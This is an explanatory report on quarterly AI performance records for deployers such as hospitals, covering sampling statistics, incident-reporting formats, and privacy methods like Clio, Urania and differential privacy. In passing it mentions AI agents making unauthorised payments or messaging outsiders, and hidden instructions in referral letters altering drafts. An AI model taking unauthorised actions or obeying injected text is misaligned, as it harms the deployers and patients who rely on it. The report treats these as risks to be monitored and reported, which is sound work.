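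Hosts and application builders can supply some of the record, so deployers need not provide everything. Stein and colleagues suggest that governments ask hosts for minutes of downtime and the volume of use by sector and region, and ask application builders for the intended use and how much the system relies on tools such as a web browser. They acknowledge that some of these figures are coarse or commercially sensitive.

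The workshop participants also raised Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less useful once people are under pressure to improve it. If the institute ranked hospitals by error rate, each hospital would have a reason to review its drafts leniently. Comparing model versions or setups would create less of this pressure.

### A sample record

This is one invented hospital's complete record for a quarter.

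| Field | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Model and version | Model A, version 4.2, throughout |
| Surrounding software | Drafting application 7.1; hospital's instructions of 3 June; access to notes, test results and prescriptions |
| Task | First drafts of discharge summaries for adult inpatients |
| Period | 1 July to 30 September 2026 |
| Exposure count | 50,000 drafts |
| Number reviewed | 400 |
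| Review method | Random sample; a clinician who did not treat the patient compares the draft and the signed summary with the patient's notes; a second clinician repeats 40 reviews |
| Errors by severity | 12 drafts with a material error (2 serious, 10 moderate); 37 with minor errors only |
| Human corrections | Clinicians corrected the material errors in 9 of the 12 drafts before signing |
| Near-misses | 6, from staff reports about all 50,000 drafts |
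| Known gaps | No follow-up after discharge; no logs for 9 August; no comparison with summaries written without AI |

**Model and surrounding software.** The record should give the model's version so that the institute can link a change in the error rate to an update. It should also describe the surrounding software, because otherwise the institute may blame the model for a fault in the hospital's instructions to it, or for a database that supplied an old list of medicines. *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* (Turri, 2026) makes the general point that an AI system's behaviour is closely tied to its context, data and components, and that a change in any of them can cause problems. A hospital should therefore start a new record when the model's version changes, even in the middle of a quarter.

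A record should state the task, the dates it covers and the exposure count. If the task is vague, the institute may average the error rates of different kinds of work. If the dates are missing, it cannot tell whether two records overlap or whether an update came before or after the errors. Multiplying the error rate by the exposure count gives an estimate of how many faulty drafts the hospital produced, but the count must include only drafts in which that error could occur. For medication errors, those are drafts for patients who take medicines. The number of staff with accounts is a poor substitute for the exposure count, since some may never use the system.

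**Number reviewed and review method.** Someone who saw only the 12 errors and the 50,000 drafts might calculate an error rate of 0.024%, which is 125 times too low. The review method matters just as much, because a hospital that reviewed only drafts that staff had complained about would find a far higher error rate than one that chose drafts at random. Reviewers also need something to check the drafts against. Rao and colleagues cite research showing that the correct answers needed to check AI systems in use often arrive late, are expensive or do not exist. The hospitals have patients' notes, although these can be wrong. An automated reviewer would be cheaper but would also make errors.

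**Errors by severity.** Without this field, a misspelt street name counts as much as a tenfold overdose. In this example, a material error is one that could have changed the patient's treatment or follow-up if nobody had corrected it, and each draft counts once, under its worst error. Existing scales may not suit this purpose, because a performance record should rate the harm an error could have caused. The MIT AI Incident Tracker's *Harm Taxonomy* has 13 types of harm, each with five levels from negligible to catastrophic, but it rates the harm from reported incidents. An overdose that a clinician spotted in a draft would probably rate as negligible, because no harm followed.

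**Human corrections.** This field separates the quality of the drafts from the quality of the care that depends on them. Clinicians missed material errors in three of the 400 drafts, so 0.75% of these signed summaries still contained a material error. If that figure rose while the error rate in drafts stayed the same, clinicians might be trusting the system too much. The total number of edits would be easier to collect but less informative, because clinicians also edit for style.

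**Near-misses.** The record needs its own definition of a near-miss. In this example, it is a material error that the signing clinician missed but someone caught before it affected the patient. A pharmacist might notice that a signed summary omits a blood thinner. The sample suggests that about 375 signed summaries in the quarter contained a material error, with a 95% range of roughly 130 to 1,100. Staff reported six near-misses. Most of the remaining errors probably went unnoticed or unreported, so the reported near-misses are useful as individual cases but a poor guide to the rate.

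A record of how AI agents perform also needs to define when an agent has overstepped its limits. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) covers breaches of implicit as well as explicit limits. The examples summarised in National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* include unauthorised payments and messages to outsiders. A bank could use these examples to define near-misses for an agent that handles its payments.

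**Known gaps.** If the institute does not know that logs are missing, it may mistake a day with few recorded errors for a safe one. A larger gap is that the record has no comparison with summaries clinicians write without AI, which also contain errors. Without that comparison, the record can show whether version 4.3 is worse than version 4.2, but not whether the hospitals should use AI for this task at all.

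### What 400 reviews can establish

The invented hospital found a material error in 12 of 400 drafts, or 3%. Another random 400 would probably give a slightly different figure, so the institute needs a range. The Wilson interval is a standard way to calculate one. For an observed rate p in a sample of n, the limits are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.03 and n = 400, the midpoint is 3.45% and the margin is 1.72 percentage points, so the interval runs from about 1.7% to 5.2%. Among 50,000 drafts, that means roughly 860 to 2,600 with a material error.

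A simpler formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), gives 1.3% to 4.7%, but it works badly when errors are few. If the reviewers had found no errors, this formula would give a range of 0% to 0%, while the Wilson interval would run from 0% to almost 1%.

With an interval this wide, the hospital cannot reliably detect modest changes. Suppose the developer updates the model and the hospital finds 20 errors in its next 400 reviews, or 5%. If the true rate had stayed the same, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 15% of the time, so the hospital could not tell whether the update had raised the error rate. But if all 40 hospitals got the same results, the institute would be comparing 480 errors with 800, each in 16,000 reviews, and chance would no longer be a plausible explanation. The institute would still have to rule out other causes, such as reviewers becoming stricter.

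### Rare events

Random samples are of little use for rare disasters. Suppose that one draft in 100,000 contains an error that could kill a patient. The number of drafts that someone must examine to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one such error is

ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − 0.00001) ≈ 300,000

or about three divided by the rate. At 400 reviews a quarter, one hospital would need more than 187 years. All 40 together would need almost five. Meanwhile, if each hospital produced 50,000 drafts a quarter, about 20 of these errors would occur every quarter. Reviewing extra drafts for high-risk patients would help if the hospital already knew where the danger lay, but it would have to report those results separately so that they did not distort the random sample.

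Rare, serious events therefore need individual case reports from anyone who notices them, with identifying details removed. Each report should include the performance record it belongs to, a description of the error, who caught it, and what happened next. These reports cannot establish the true rate of such events, but they can set a minimum. Five confirmed cases among two million drafts would mean a rate of at least 2.5 per million.

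Case reports also give the institute something to investigate, since incident records provide evaluators with actual behaviour to test for, as Hoefer points out. Because a model's outputs vary from run to run, the hospital should keep the original input, output and settings on its own systems to help evaluators reproduce the event. According to Help Net Security, CISA's guidance requires US federal agencies to keep logs searchable for six months and retrievable for a year. The same periods would usually give the institute time to read a quarterly record and ask about a case.

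### Existing formats

Most existing formats are for incidents. Incident databases use different criteria, so *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) proposes a common structure that would let analysts find trends across them. The formats below could all contribute to a performance record, but none replaces it.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has the most international reporting framework. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, collected 88 possible criteria from two incident databases, a portal for product recalls and a scheme for classifying AI systems. They kept the 29 that appeared in at least three of the four sources or added essential detail, and made seven of them mandatory. The 88 candidates included the harm, the people affected, the economic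 sector, the model and its task.

The framework accepts reports of hazards, which could plausibly lead to harm, as well as incidents, so it could include the hospitals' near-misses. But each report covers an event, so there is no place to record a quarter in which the system mostly worked. The framework is also meant to let anyone submit a report, and a member of the public would be unlikely to know how many drafts a hospital had produced.

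The EU has drafted a form for the serious incidents that providers of high-risk AI systems will have to report. According to *How to report serious AI incidents*, a summary by the law firm OlarteMoure, the form has five sections and the European Commission wants its approach to align with the OECD's. The first section of *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025) has separate entries for the dates when the incident happened, when it was detected and when the manufacturer realised it had to report it. The hospitals' case reports should copy this, because the dates show how long an error went unnoticed. The form also distinguishes initial, follow-up and final reports. But it covers one serious incident at a time, so it would miss the nine drafts that clinicians corrected. The template that the Commission published in November 2025 for developers of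 the largest general-purpose models is also for serious incidents, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025).

OpenTelemetry is an open-source standard for the data that software records about its own operation. Its conventions for generative AI give common names to details of each request to a model, such as the model used, the amount of text processed and the time taken. An application that follows them could record the model's name automatically and help with the exposure count, although one draft may take several requests, so counting requests could overstate the number of drafts. The main omission is clinical judgement, because technical data about a request cannot show that a summary omitted a blood thinner, how serious the omission was or whether a clinician noticed.

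NIST may eventually produce a format closer to what the exchange needs, but it has not written one yet. Its Internal Report 8621, published on 2 November 2026, covers a May workshop on AI incidents with more than 400 participants. According to the trade publication ExecutiveGov, participants asked for common formats for documenting and reporting incidents, consistent terms, and detailed records of models, data sources and outside suppliers.

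NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) includes plans to revise the agency's guide to incident response and to work on monitoring and information sharing. The trade publication MeriTalk reports that the revised guide may cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that cause harm. A harmful discharge summary would fit there, even if nobody had attacked the hospital's computers. But the plans have no deadlines and focus on incidents, so a hospital would still have nowhere to report its 50,000 ordinary drafts.

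### A small core and the burden of filling it

A single national form cannot suit every sector. An institute that wants to reproduce the hospitals' errors needs to know whether they involve medicines, diagnoses or follow-up appointments, while a bank's form would need categories for income and debts. Most deployers would leave most of the form blank if it included all of these categories. Without any of them, the institute would know that 3% of drafts contained an error but not what to test.

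One compromise would be to follow the Institute for Security and Technology's *Cyber Incident Reporting Framework* (2024), which recommends a limited set of fields that every organisation must complete and further fields that depend on the type of incident. *AI Incidents* (Dixon and Frase, 2025) similarly proposes standard components for mandatory AI reports, which should also inform voluntary reports and those from the public. The 11 fields in the sample are a reasonable core for a performance record. A health module could divide the 12 errors by type, and an agent module could record blocked actions.

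The core fields need shared terms so that answers can be compared. CISA's revised form for reporting cyber incidents uses a public catalogue of attackers' techniques so that the agency's analysts can spot possible links between attacks on different organisations. Help Net Security's *CISA tweaks cyber incident form to spot attacks that might be linked* (2026) reports that the agency expects the form to take 30 minutes to complete, including the time to gather information.

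A performance record might take about as long to fill in once the hospital had its figures, but producing those figures would take much longer. If each review in the invented example takes 15 minutes, 400 reviews and 40 repeats take 110 hours a quarter. Across 40 hospitals, that is 4,400 hours a quarter, roughly the working time of nine full-time clinicians. Hospitals that already check their drafts this way would have little extra work, but the others would have to take the time from patients or hire staff. Several participants told Rao and colleagues that monitoring was costly and that some organisations might avoid it for that reason.

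Review is most burdensome for small deployers, because the precision of a sample depends on its size and hardly at all on the number of drafts it comes from. Suppose that another invented hospital produces 2,000 drafts a quarter. To match the large hospital's precision every quarter, it would need the same 110 hours of review, despite producing one twenty-fifth as many drafts. If it reviewed 100 drafts instead and found three errors, the work would take about 27 hours, but the interval would widen to between 1.0% and 8.5%. After a year it would have reviewed 400 drafts and could report as precise a rate as the large hospital does each quarter. But a year's figures may cover several versions of the model, so the small hospital should keep separate counts for each version, even though the institute could draw conclusions from them only by combining them with other hospitals' records.

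The paperwork is easier to reduce. Turri suggests linking incident reports to government registers of AI systems, which typically list a system's purpose, its inputs and outputs, and who is responsible for it. If performance records used the same registers, a hospital could describe its system once and afterwards give only a reference number. The supplier could fill in the model's version and the software details, which it knows better than the hospital. Participants in NIST's May workshop wanted contracts to guarantee access to this kind of information, because suppliers often control the technical records.

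A clinic that produces a few dozen drafts a month should probably not have to review a sample. It could report its exposure count once a year and send a case report when something serious happens. The institute would learn little about the clinic's error rate, but it would still hear about rare events. The institute should also review the core from time to time. Stein and colleagues recommend that governments request a piece of data, analyse it and then judge whether it was useful. The institute should remove any field that nobody has used after a year or two.

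## Removing personal and confidential information before a record leaves

The hypothetical hospital's quarterly record contains no names, but it could still reveal information that the hospital has a duty or a good reason to keep private. Reports of single cases carry more risk because each describes one event. Before sharing either, the hospital has to work out what someone could learn from it and whom that could harm.

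### What a record can reveal

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, let outside researchers study how people use Claude. Its *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”*, published afterwards in August 2026, names four such harms. Someone might link a person to their use of the system, learn a sensitive fact about an identifiable person, learn one about the members of a small group, or connect an organisation with an activity it has not made public. The list was written for chatbot conversations, and the table adapts it to deployers' records, with invented examples.

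| At risk | What a reader might learn | Who might use it |
|---|---|---|
| Patients or customers | That a particular person was in hospital, and why | Relatives, employers, insurers |
| Staff | Which clinician signed a summary with a serious error | Managers, lawyers |
| Clients' secrets | A company's planned takeover, from a bank's loan file | Competitors, share traders |
| Security | That hidden instructions in a referral letter reached the model | Attackers |
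| The deployer's commercial position | Its error rate and how heavily it relies on one supplier | Rivals, or the supplier when the contract is up for renewal |

The main worry is people outside the institute, who may see records that leak or figures the institute publishes from them. Anthropic therefore uses the "motivated intruder" test from Britain's data protection regulator, which assumes a competent person who wants to identify someone and will use any public source to do it. Anthropic also assumes this person has the best available AI models. Data counts as anonymous only if this person cannot isolate one individual's record, match it to information held elsewhere, or infer anything specific about an individual.

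The minimum safe group size depends on how sensitive the information is. Narrowing a finding to 20 people who like swimming does little harm, but Anthropic would worry about narrowing one to 20 people who want advice on ending a relationship. A hospital could likewise accept smaller groups for misspelt addresses than for psychiatric diagnoses.

### How times and details identify people

Times and other details can identify a person even after the hospital removes the name. The invented hospital produces 50,000 drafts in 92 days, or about 23 an hour. A case report might omit the patient's name but give the hour of discharge, the patient's sex and their age to the nearest decade. The hour leaves about 23 candidates, sex reduces them to about 11, and age may leave only one or two. A neighbour who saw the patient come home could then learn that the patient takes a blood thinner, because the report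 says the summary omitted it. A colleague with the staff rota could identify the clinician from the time of signing alone.

The same problem affects records of AI agents. If a bank's agent made three unauthorised payments, any of the recipients could recognise the case because their own statements show when the money arrived.

Giving only the quarter of the year instead of the exact time would protect the patient much better. If the institute needs to know whether an error came before or after a model update, the hospital can supply the model's version number. Every precise detail is worth checking in this way, because the institute often needs only something it would infer from that detail.

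### Five basic defences

The simplest defence is to **collect less**, since nobody can leak information that was never recorded. The performance record already leaves out names and the text of drafts. But the institute cannot later answer questions that depend on the missing information.

**Redaction** removes names, addresses and other identifying details from free text. It can miss some, and what remains may identify the person anyway. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, tested this by telling language models to summarise 100 synthetic medical conversations and leave out identifying information. A small Claude model kept the patient's age in 22% of the summaries, gender in 53% and the disease in 49%. A Gemma model kept the age in only 2%, while a Qwen model kept symptoms in 92%. A model that kept the disease was arguably following its instructions, because a disease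 is not an identifier in itself, but combined with an age and a gender it may point to one person. A hospital can't solve this by redacting the disease as well, because the institute often needs it to understand the error.

A hospital can also **replace identifiers** with codes, which lets the institute match a follow-up report to the original. But if a patient keeps the same code, their records build up into a history that may be unique even when each event in it is common. If the hospital makes the codes by running nine-digit patient numbers through a publicly known scrambling formula, an attacker can run all one billion possible numbers through the same formula and look for a match. Random codes prevent this, but the hospital then has to guard the list that connects the codes to patients.

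**Grouping into categories** means reporting "aged 70 to 79" instead of 74, or "surgery" instead of a named ward. A common standard, k-anonymity, requires every combination of categories in the data to cover at least k people. It fails to protect them when everyone in a group shares the same sensitive fact. If a table shows that all six men in their eighties on the surgical wards had a serious error in their drafts, a reader who knows one of those men learns that his drafts had a serious error. Groups also shrink quickly as categories are added. Two sexes, eight age bands and ten specialties make 160 combinations, so 400 reviewed drafts would leave an average of 2.5 in each.

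Finally, the hospital can **suppress small counts**, for example by replacing any number below five with a dash. But readers can sometimes recover the number by subtraction. The invented hospital found 12 drafts with material errors, of which ten were moderate and two serious. If it hides the two but publishes the 12 and the ten, readers can work out the two, so it would have to suppress the ten as well. Anthropic acknowledges this weakness in its own releases, giving the example of a group of 100 conversations in which 70% show low frustration and 29% medium, so the remaining one must be high. Anthropic counts this as a harm only if it leads to one of the four disclosures on its list, which is reasonable for frustration. Suppressing small counts also hides how many serious errors there were, and those are the errors the institute most wants to hear about.

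### How Clio combines the defences

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how Anthropic combined several of these defences to study how people use Claude without having staff read their conversations. The system works in six steps:

1. Claude reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what the user asked for, with instructions to leave out private information. These answers are "facets". Ordinary software supplies simpler ones, such as the number of messages.
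2. Another model converts each answer into a list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings have similar numbers. A standard algorithm, k-means, then sorts them into clusters.
3. Clio discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
4. Claude reads a sample of the answers in each remaining cluster and writes a title and a short summary, again with instructions to omit private information.
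5. A model checks the summaries and removes any cluster that still contains private information.
6. Clio arranges the clusters in a hierarchy, so that analysts can start with "writing assistance" and move down to narrower topics.

Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics in 15 languages to measure Clio's accuracy. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right one of 20 categories, compared with 5% expected from random guessing. Its accuracy fell to 84% on a similar set about harmful topics. In a separate check, people read 200 conversations and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. Processing 100,000 conversations cost an estimated $49, so expense is unlikely to stop a large deployer from using Clio's method.

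Anthropic tested privacy on a sample of 5,000 real conversations, using an AI auditor that graded text from 1 (identifies an individual) to 5 (identifies nobody). About 10% of the raw conversations scored 1 or 2. After the first summaries, this fell to about 1.5%. Almost all the final cluster summaries scored 5, and none scored below 4. The auditor graded 98% of 1,237 test examples correctly. These are good results, but Anthropic was testing its own system with its own model as the judge. Each cluster summary also covers many conversations, so the sample produced far fewer than 5,000 summaries, enough to rule out frequent leaks but not rare ones.

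Tamkin and colleagues also describe Clio's limits. The model may misread a conversation, and a broad label can hide an important subtopic. Clio shows what people discussed but not what they did next, and it cannot prove that a type of misuse is absent. Because it discards small clusters, it cannot find a single extreme case. A hospital could use a similar tool to group clinicians' comments on drafts and might find that many concern medicine schedules, but the tool would miss a single comment about a potentially fatal dose.

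The research also excludes business customers, so its published results reveal little about hospitals and banks that use Claude under contract.

### Outside use and outside criticism

Clio was renamed Anthropic Insights in August 2026, according to a note on Anthropic's *Clio* (2024). That month the company reported on a pilot in which teams from Stanford, Oxford and the non-profit METR each studied about 250,000 conversations. The teams chose their own questions but received only cluster descriptions and counts. Anthropic's staff read every description before the teams received it, and edited or removed between 1.8% and 3.3% of the clusters in each study.

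The pilot showed that this kind of privacy makes some errors hard to catch. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* reports that a badly worded question can put conversations in misleading categories, and nobody can read the conversations to check. The teams first tried their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, but some questions that worked there gave misleading results on Claude's data. Asking the model to name a problem in every conversation is especially risky, because the model will name one even when there is none. Anthropic advises researchers to include an answer such as "nothing notable". A hospital that used a model to look for errors in its drafts would need the same option, or it would overstate its error rate.

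Anthropic also gave privacy researchers at Imperial College London the clusters and a description of the threats it was guarding against. The researchers had two weeks to try to identify someone. They could not, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project because the cluster's description had kept some of the project's distinctive wording. Anthropic doesn't consider this a breach, since the link identified no person or organisation, but it plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster substantially.

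Annamalai and colleagues argue that the audit does not settle the matter. They studied an attacker who plants their own conversations in the data and then reads the published summaries. They tested the attack on a local copy of Anthropic's system, not the live one, using 1,000 real conversations from WildChat and adding synthetic medical conversations as targets. The attacker knew each target's age, gender and one symptom, and tried to pick the target's disease from a list.

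When the system ran on Claude models, the best version of the attack identified the correct disease in 39% of cases, compared with 22% for an educated guess from the same facts. With Qwen models, it succeeded in 81%. A cautious attacker, who answered only when a summary revealed the disease, answered for 17% of targets with Claude and 65% with Qwen. Those answers were almost always correct, and always correct with Claude. Larger datasets offered better protection, but among 100,000 conversations, a cautious attacker who knew five symptoms could still identify the disease for 2% of targets with Claude.

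Anthropic had considered planted conversations and judged them impractical, because it publishes the dates of a study's sample only afterwards, the planted text would have to be picked at random from a huge volume of traffic, and staff read the results. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, may learn a study's design in advance, and that malicious actors already insert conversations in bulk. Their co-author Peter Kairouz also worked on Google's rival system, described below, which may partly explain their enthusiasm for formal guarantees.

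The audit suggests that an outsider cannot identify people by studying that one release, but the attack shows that the automated layers can fail when someone manipulates the input. Neither test measures how likely the attack is in practice. The hospitals' risk would depend on who can add text to their records. An outsider would struggle to create 50 fake inpatients, but anyone can type into a chatbot on a hospital's public website.

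### The differencing attack

Accurate totals can expose someone through a differencing attack, in which one total is subtracted from another. Suppose that the invented hospital reports 12 drafts with material errors among 400 reviewed. One patient then withdraws from the review, and the hospital issues a corrected record with 11 errors among 399. Anyone who knows which patient withdrew can compare the two records and learn that her draft contained a material error. If the corrected record had shown 12 errors among 399, they would have learned that her draft had no material error.

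None of the basic defences prevents it, because neither record contains a name or a code, every group has hundreds of people, and both error counts are too large to trigger a typical suppression rule.

One precaution is to avoid releasing two figures about almost the same people. Anthropic argues that nobody can usefully combine its studies, because each draws a fresh random sample from its own period. But a hospital sometimes has to publish corrected figures for a quarter, and it may not know what its regulator or a local newspaper has already published about the same patients. It needs a method that still protects patients when an attacker has other information about them.

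### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much one person's data can affect a published result. The usual way to achieve this is to add random noise. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *URANIA*, give the standard definition. Take any two datasets, x and x′, that are identical except that one contains an extra record. A method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set of possible results E,

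Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

The smaller ε (epsilon) is, the less anyone can learn from the result about whether a particular record was in the data. δ (delta) allows a small probability that this limit fails, and it can be zero for simple counts. If ε is 0.5 and δ is zero, no result can be more than e^0.5, or about 1.65, times as likely with the record as without it.

For a count, the hospital can use the Laplace mechanism. It adds a random number z, drawn from a distribution with density

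(1/2b) × e^(−|z|/b), where b = Δ/ε

Here Δ is the most that one patient can change the count, and b is the scale of the noise. If each patient has only one reviewed draft, Δ is 1, so an ε of 0.5 gives a scale of 2. The chance that the noise is further than t from zero is e^(−t/b), which is 5% when t = 2 × ln 20, or about 6. So 95% of the time, the hospital's true count of 12 would come out between about 6 and 18.

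An attacker now learns very little from the subtraction. The true counts still differ by one, but each has its own noise, so the difference between the published figures could easily be anything from −7 to 9. Someone who previously thought it 50% likely that the patient's draft contained an error could raise that to at most about 62% after seeing one noisy count. The hospital can publish the 400 and the 399 exactly only if the patient's participation is not secret. If it is, the hospital has to add noise to those numbers too.

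The published error rate could be anywhere from about 1.5% to 4.5%, but an estimate from a sample of 400 would not be very precise even without the noise. Chance variation in which drafts the hospital picks has a standard deviation of about 3.4 errors, and the noise has a standard deviation of about 2.8. The combined standard deviation is about 4.4, so the noise makes the estimate about 30% less precise. The noise matters less once the institute adds up the counts from many hospitals.

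### The privacy budget

Each release about the same patients gives an attacker more information about them. If the hospital publishes the same count four times with fresh noise, the attacker can average the results and halve the typical error. The basic rule is to add up the epsilons, so four releases at 0.5 have a total epsilon of 2. At that level, an attacker who started out 50% sure could in the worst case become about 88% sure.

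The hospital could instead divide a budget of 0.5 among the four releases. Each would have an epsilon of 0.125 and a noise scale of 8, so the noise could reach about 24 in either direction, which would make a count of 12 useless. The hospital would do better to decide at the start which figures the institute needs and publish each once.

Privacy losses do not add up in this way when releases cover different patients. If the hospital reviews one group's drafts in July and another group's in October, the loss is 0.5 for a patient in one group and 1 for a patient in both. The same rule applies within a record. Each draft counts once, under its worst error, so one budget of 0.5 covers the numbers of serious, moderate and minor cases together. Releasing the number of drafts that clinicians corrected as a separate figure would use more budget, because it describes the same people. To avoid this,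 the hospital could divide each severity level into corrected and uncorrected drafts and add noise to those counts.

All of this assumes one draft per patient. If a patient could have three drafts in the sample, Δ would be 3 and the noise would need to be three times as large. The hospital can avoid this by picking patients at random and then taking one draft for each.

Differential privacy hides the individual patient but not the hospital's approximate error rate, which may be commercially sensitive. The guarantee applies only to the noisy figures, so it offers no protection if the hospital publishes exact ones elsewhere. Someone has to hold the true data to add the noise. The formula doesn't determine how much privacy loss is acceptable, so the hospital and the institute have to agree on a privacy budget.

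### Urania and the loss of detail

Adding noise is easy with numbers but harder with written summaries. Tamkin and colleagues said Clio's rich descriptions made formal privacy guarantees difficult. Liu and colleagues at Google built Urania to provide such a guarantee.

Like Clio, Urania begins by summarising each conversation and converting the summary into numbers. It then finds cluster centres with a differentially private version of k-means and assigns each conversation to the nearest centre. It adds noise to each cluster's size and skips any cluster whose noisy size falls below a threshold. Urania then samples conversations from each remaining cluster, and a language model chooses up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a fixed list of about 200. Urania adds noise to the keyword counts and keeps the most common keywords. Finally, a language model writes the cluster's summary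 from those keywords alone.

The main difference from Clio is the last step, in which the model writes the summary from the keywords alone and so cannot reveal a detail they do not contain. The guarantee therefore holds even if the language models fail to follow their instructions, whereas Clio relies on them to recognise private information.

The total budget is the sum of Urania's budgets for clustering, cluster sizes and keywords. Liu and colleagues tested several budgets on a public collection of chatbot conversations. Because Clio's code was not public, they compared Urania with a simplified version of Clio they built. Topic coverage is the share of topics in the simplified Clio's summaries that also appeared in Urania's. The totals below include the budget for creating the keyword list.

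| Setting in Liu and colleagues | Total epsilon | Topic coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No privacy | No limit | 0.907 |
| Very low privacy | 17 | 0.723 |
| Low privacy | 14 | 0.461 |
| Medium privacy | 8 | 0.271 |
| High privacy | 5 | 0.078 |

The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at the "very low" privacy setting to 300 at "high". Even "high" privacy is a loose guarantee in theory, because its epsilon is ten times that of the hospital's count. At that level, one conversation could make a result up to 148 times as likely, but this is the worst case and the actual leakage may be much smaller.

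For example, when a user asked whether the chatbot spoke Russian, the simplified Clio filed the conversation under Russian language support, while Urania filed it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". Liu and colleagues suggest that the word "Russian" may not have been on the keyword list. In a hospital, a question about a particular blood thinner could end up under "medication" if the drug's name was not on the list. The institute could reduce this problem by writing the keyword list itself, from public sources, to cover the faults it is looking for.

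Some of the other results are less favourable than they seem. Language models preferred Urania's summaries to the simplified Clio's in 62% to 70% of comparisons, but when a model scored the summaries separately, both systems averaged below 1.4 out of 5. Liu and colleagues suspect that human judges would be more likely to notice the missing detail. They also tested whether an observer could tell from the summaries that one sensitive conversation was in the data. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is certainty, the observer scored 0.53 against Urania and 0.58 against the simplified Clio. With only 200 runs for each system, chance could explain that gap. The mathematical proof is a better reason to trust Urania, but it covers only one conversation at a time, so a person who had 50 conversations has much weaker protection.

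Google has since used Urania on real data in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026), which studies conversations in which people asked Google's Nano Banana model to create or edit images. Urania was a sensible choice because the researchers wanted broad trends and the images sometimes showed users or their families. Other researchers are working on the loss of detail. *SHIP* (2026) presents a new differentially private method and compares it with Urania and other systems.

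### A separate route for serious incidents

Noise works for routine statistics because the institute cares about the overall rate rather than any one patient, but it doesn't work for a single serious incident. Suppose exactly one of the invented hospital's drafts in a quarter had an error that could have killed a patient, and the hospital published the count of such errors with whole-number noise at an epsilon of 0.5. It would report one or more errors about 62% of the time, and a hospital with none would do so about 38% of the time. A larger epsilon would make the count more accurate but would reveal more about that patient. The institute also wouldn't learn what went wrong, which it needs to know to reproduce the fault.

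Hospitals therefore need a restricted way to report serious incidents, so that they can send an identifiable case report to a few named people at the institute. Anthropic makes a similar exception when its staff use Clio to investigate abuse. They turn off the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and can trace results to individual accounts. Tamkin and colleagues say that only a small number of authorised staff can see these results. In one case, staff found a network of accounts producing spam for search engines, although no single conversation broke the rules.

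The hospital should still remove whatever the investigation does not need. It can use a random code instead of the patient's name, give the model's version instead of the exact time, and keep the full notes on its own computers unless the institute asks for a specific part. If the institute needs to examine the notes, a secure enclave might let it do so without taking a copy. Even after these steps, the institute should treat the report as identifiable, since a rare disease or an unusual mistake may be enough to identify the patient. It should log who opens the report and set a date for deleting it. Data protection law determines whether the hospital may send the report at all.

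Security weaknesses need similar care. In the pilot, Anthropic told the outside researchers about most of the misuse its system had found but removed descriptions of how users had got round its safeguards. An institute could tell all forty hospitals that hidden instructions in referral letters can alter a draft, and share the exact wording only with the supplier that has to fix the fault.

The institute must also keep the two routes, noisy counts and case reports, separate in what it publishes. If it released a noisy count of a hospital's serious errors and then announced that the hospital had submitted exactly two case reports, the noise would no longer protect those two patients.

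## Combining figures from many organisations without collecting their records

Adding noise to one hospital's figures protects its patients, but the institute needs totals from all forty hospitals in the invented example to compare versions of the model. The simplest way to get them is for every hospital to send its records to a central database. Three other arrangements reveal less. The institute can send the same query to every hospital and collect the answers. The hospitals can use secret sharing, which splits each number into random-looking parts so that two servers can compute the total without either learning any hospital's figure. Or they can send encrypted records to a secure enclave, a hardware-protected area of a computer that shields its data from the computer's operator.

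| Arrangement | What the institute sees | Whom everyone must trust | Cost | Questions it can ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central database | Every record | The institute, including its security | Low to build, high to protect | Any, including ones it thinks of later |
| Queries to each organisation | Each organisation's answer, possibly without its name | Each organisation to answer honestly; the author of the queries to keep them safe | High at first, because everyone must convert their data; then low | Any that the shared fields can answer |
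| Secret sharing | Only the total | At least one server for privacy; both for a correct total | Two independent operators | Counts, sums and similar calculations chosen in advance |
| Secure enclave | Only the output of approved code | The chip's manufacturer and anyone with physical access to the machine | Special hardware and skilled engineers | Almost any, including ones that require reading text |

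The costs in the table are judgements about where the work falls, not published prices.

A central database works well for performance records that hospitals have already made safe to share. Forty records a quarter, with 11 fields each, would fit in a spreadsheet. The database would be much riskier if it also held the 16,000 reviewed drafts and the patients' notes behind them. The institute could use those to answer a new question in an afternoon, such as whether errors are more common in drafts for patients who take blood thinners, but one break-in would expose patients from every hospital. Some hospitals would probably refuse to take part, and if those with the most errors were the most likely to refuse, the national error rate would look lower than it is.

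### How Sentinel sends queries to the data

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faces a similar problem with medicines, because the evidence of rare side effects is scattered across the records of many healthcare organisations. Its Sentinel system leaves the records where they are. The organisations, which it calls data partners, hold medical bills and electronic health records, and each one controls who can use its data, according to Sentinel Initiative's *How Sentinel Works*. A safety question goes through five steps:

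1. The FDA asks a question, such as whether a drug raises the risk of a disease.
2. The Sentinel Operations Center, which coordinates the network, sends the same program to each partner.
3. The partners run it on their own computers, behind their own firewalls.
4. They return the results, usually as totals, through a secure file-sharing system.
5. The centre gives the FDA the combined result and usually the separate result from each partner, in most cases without naming the partners.

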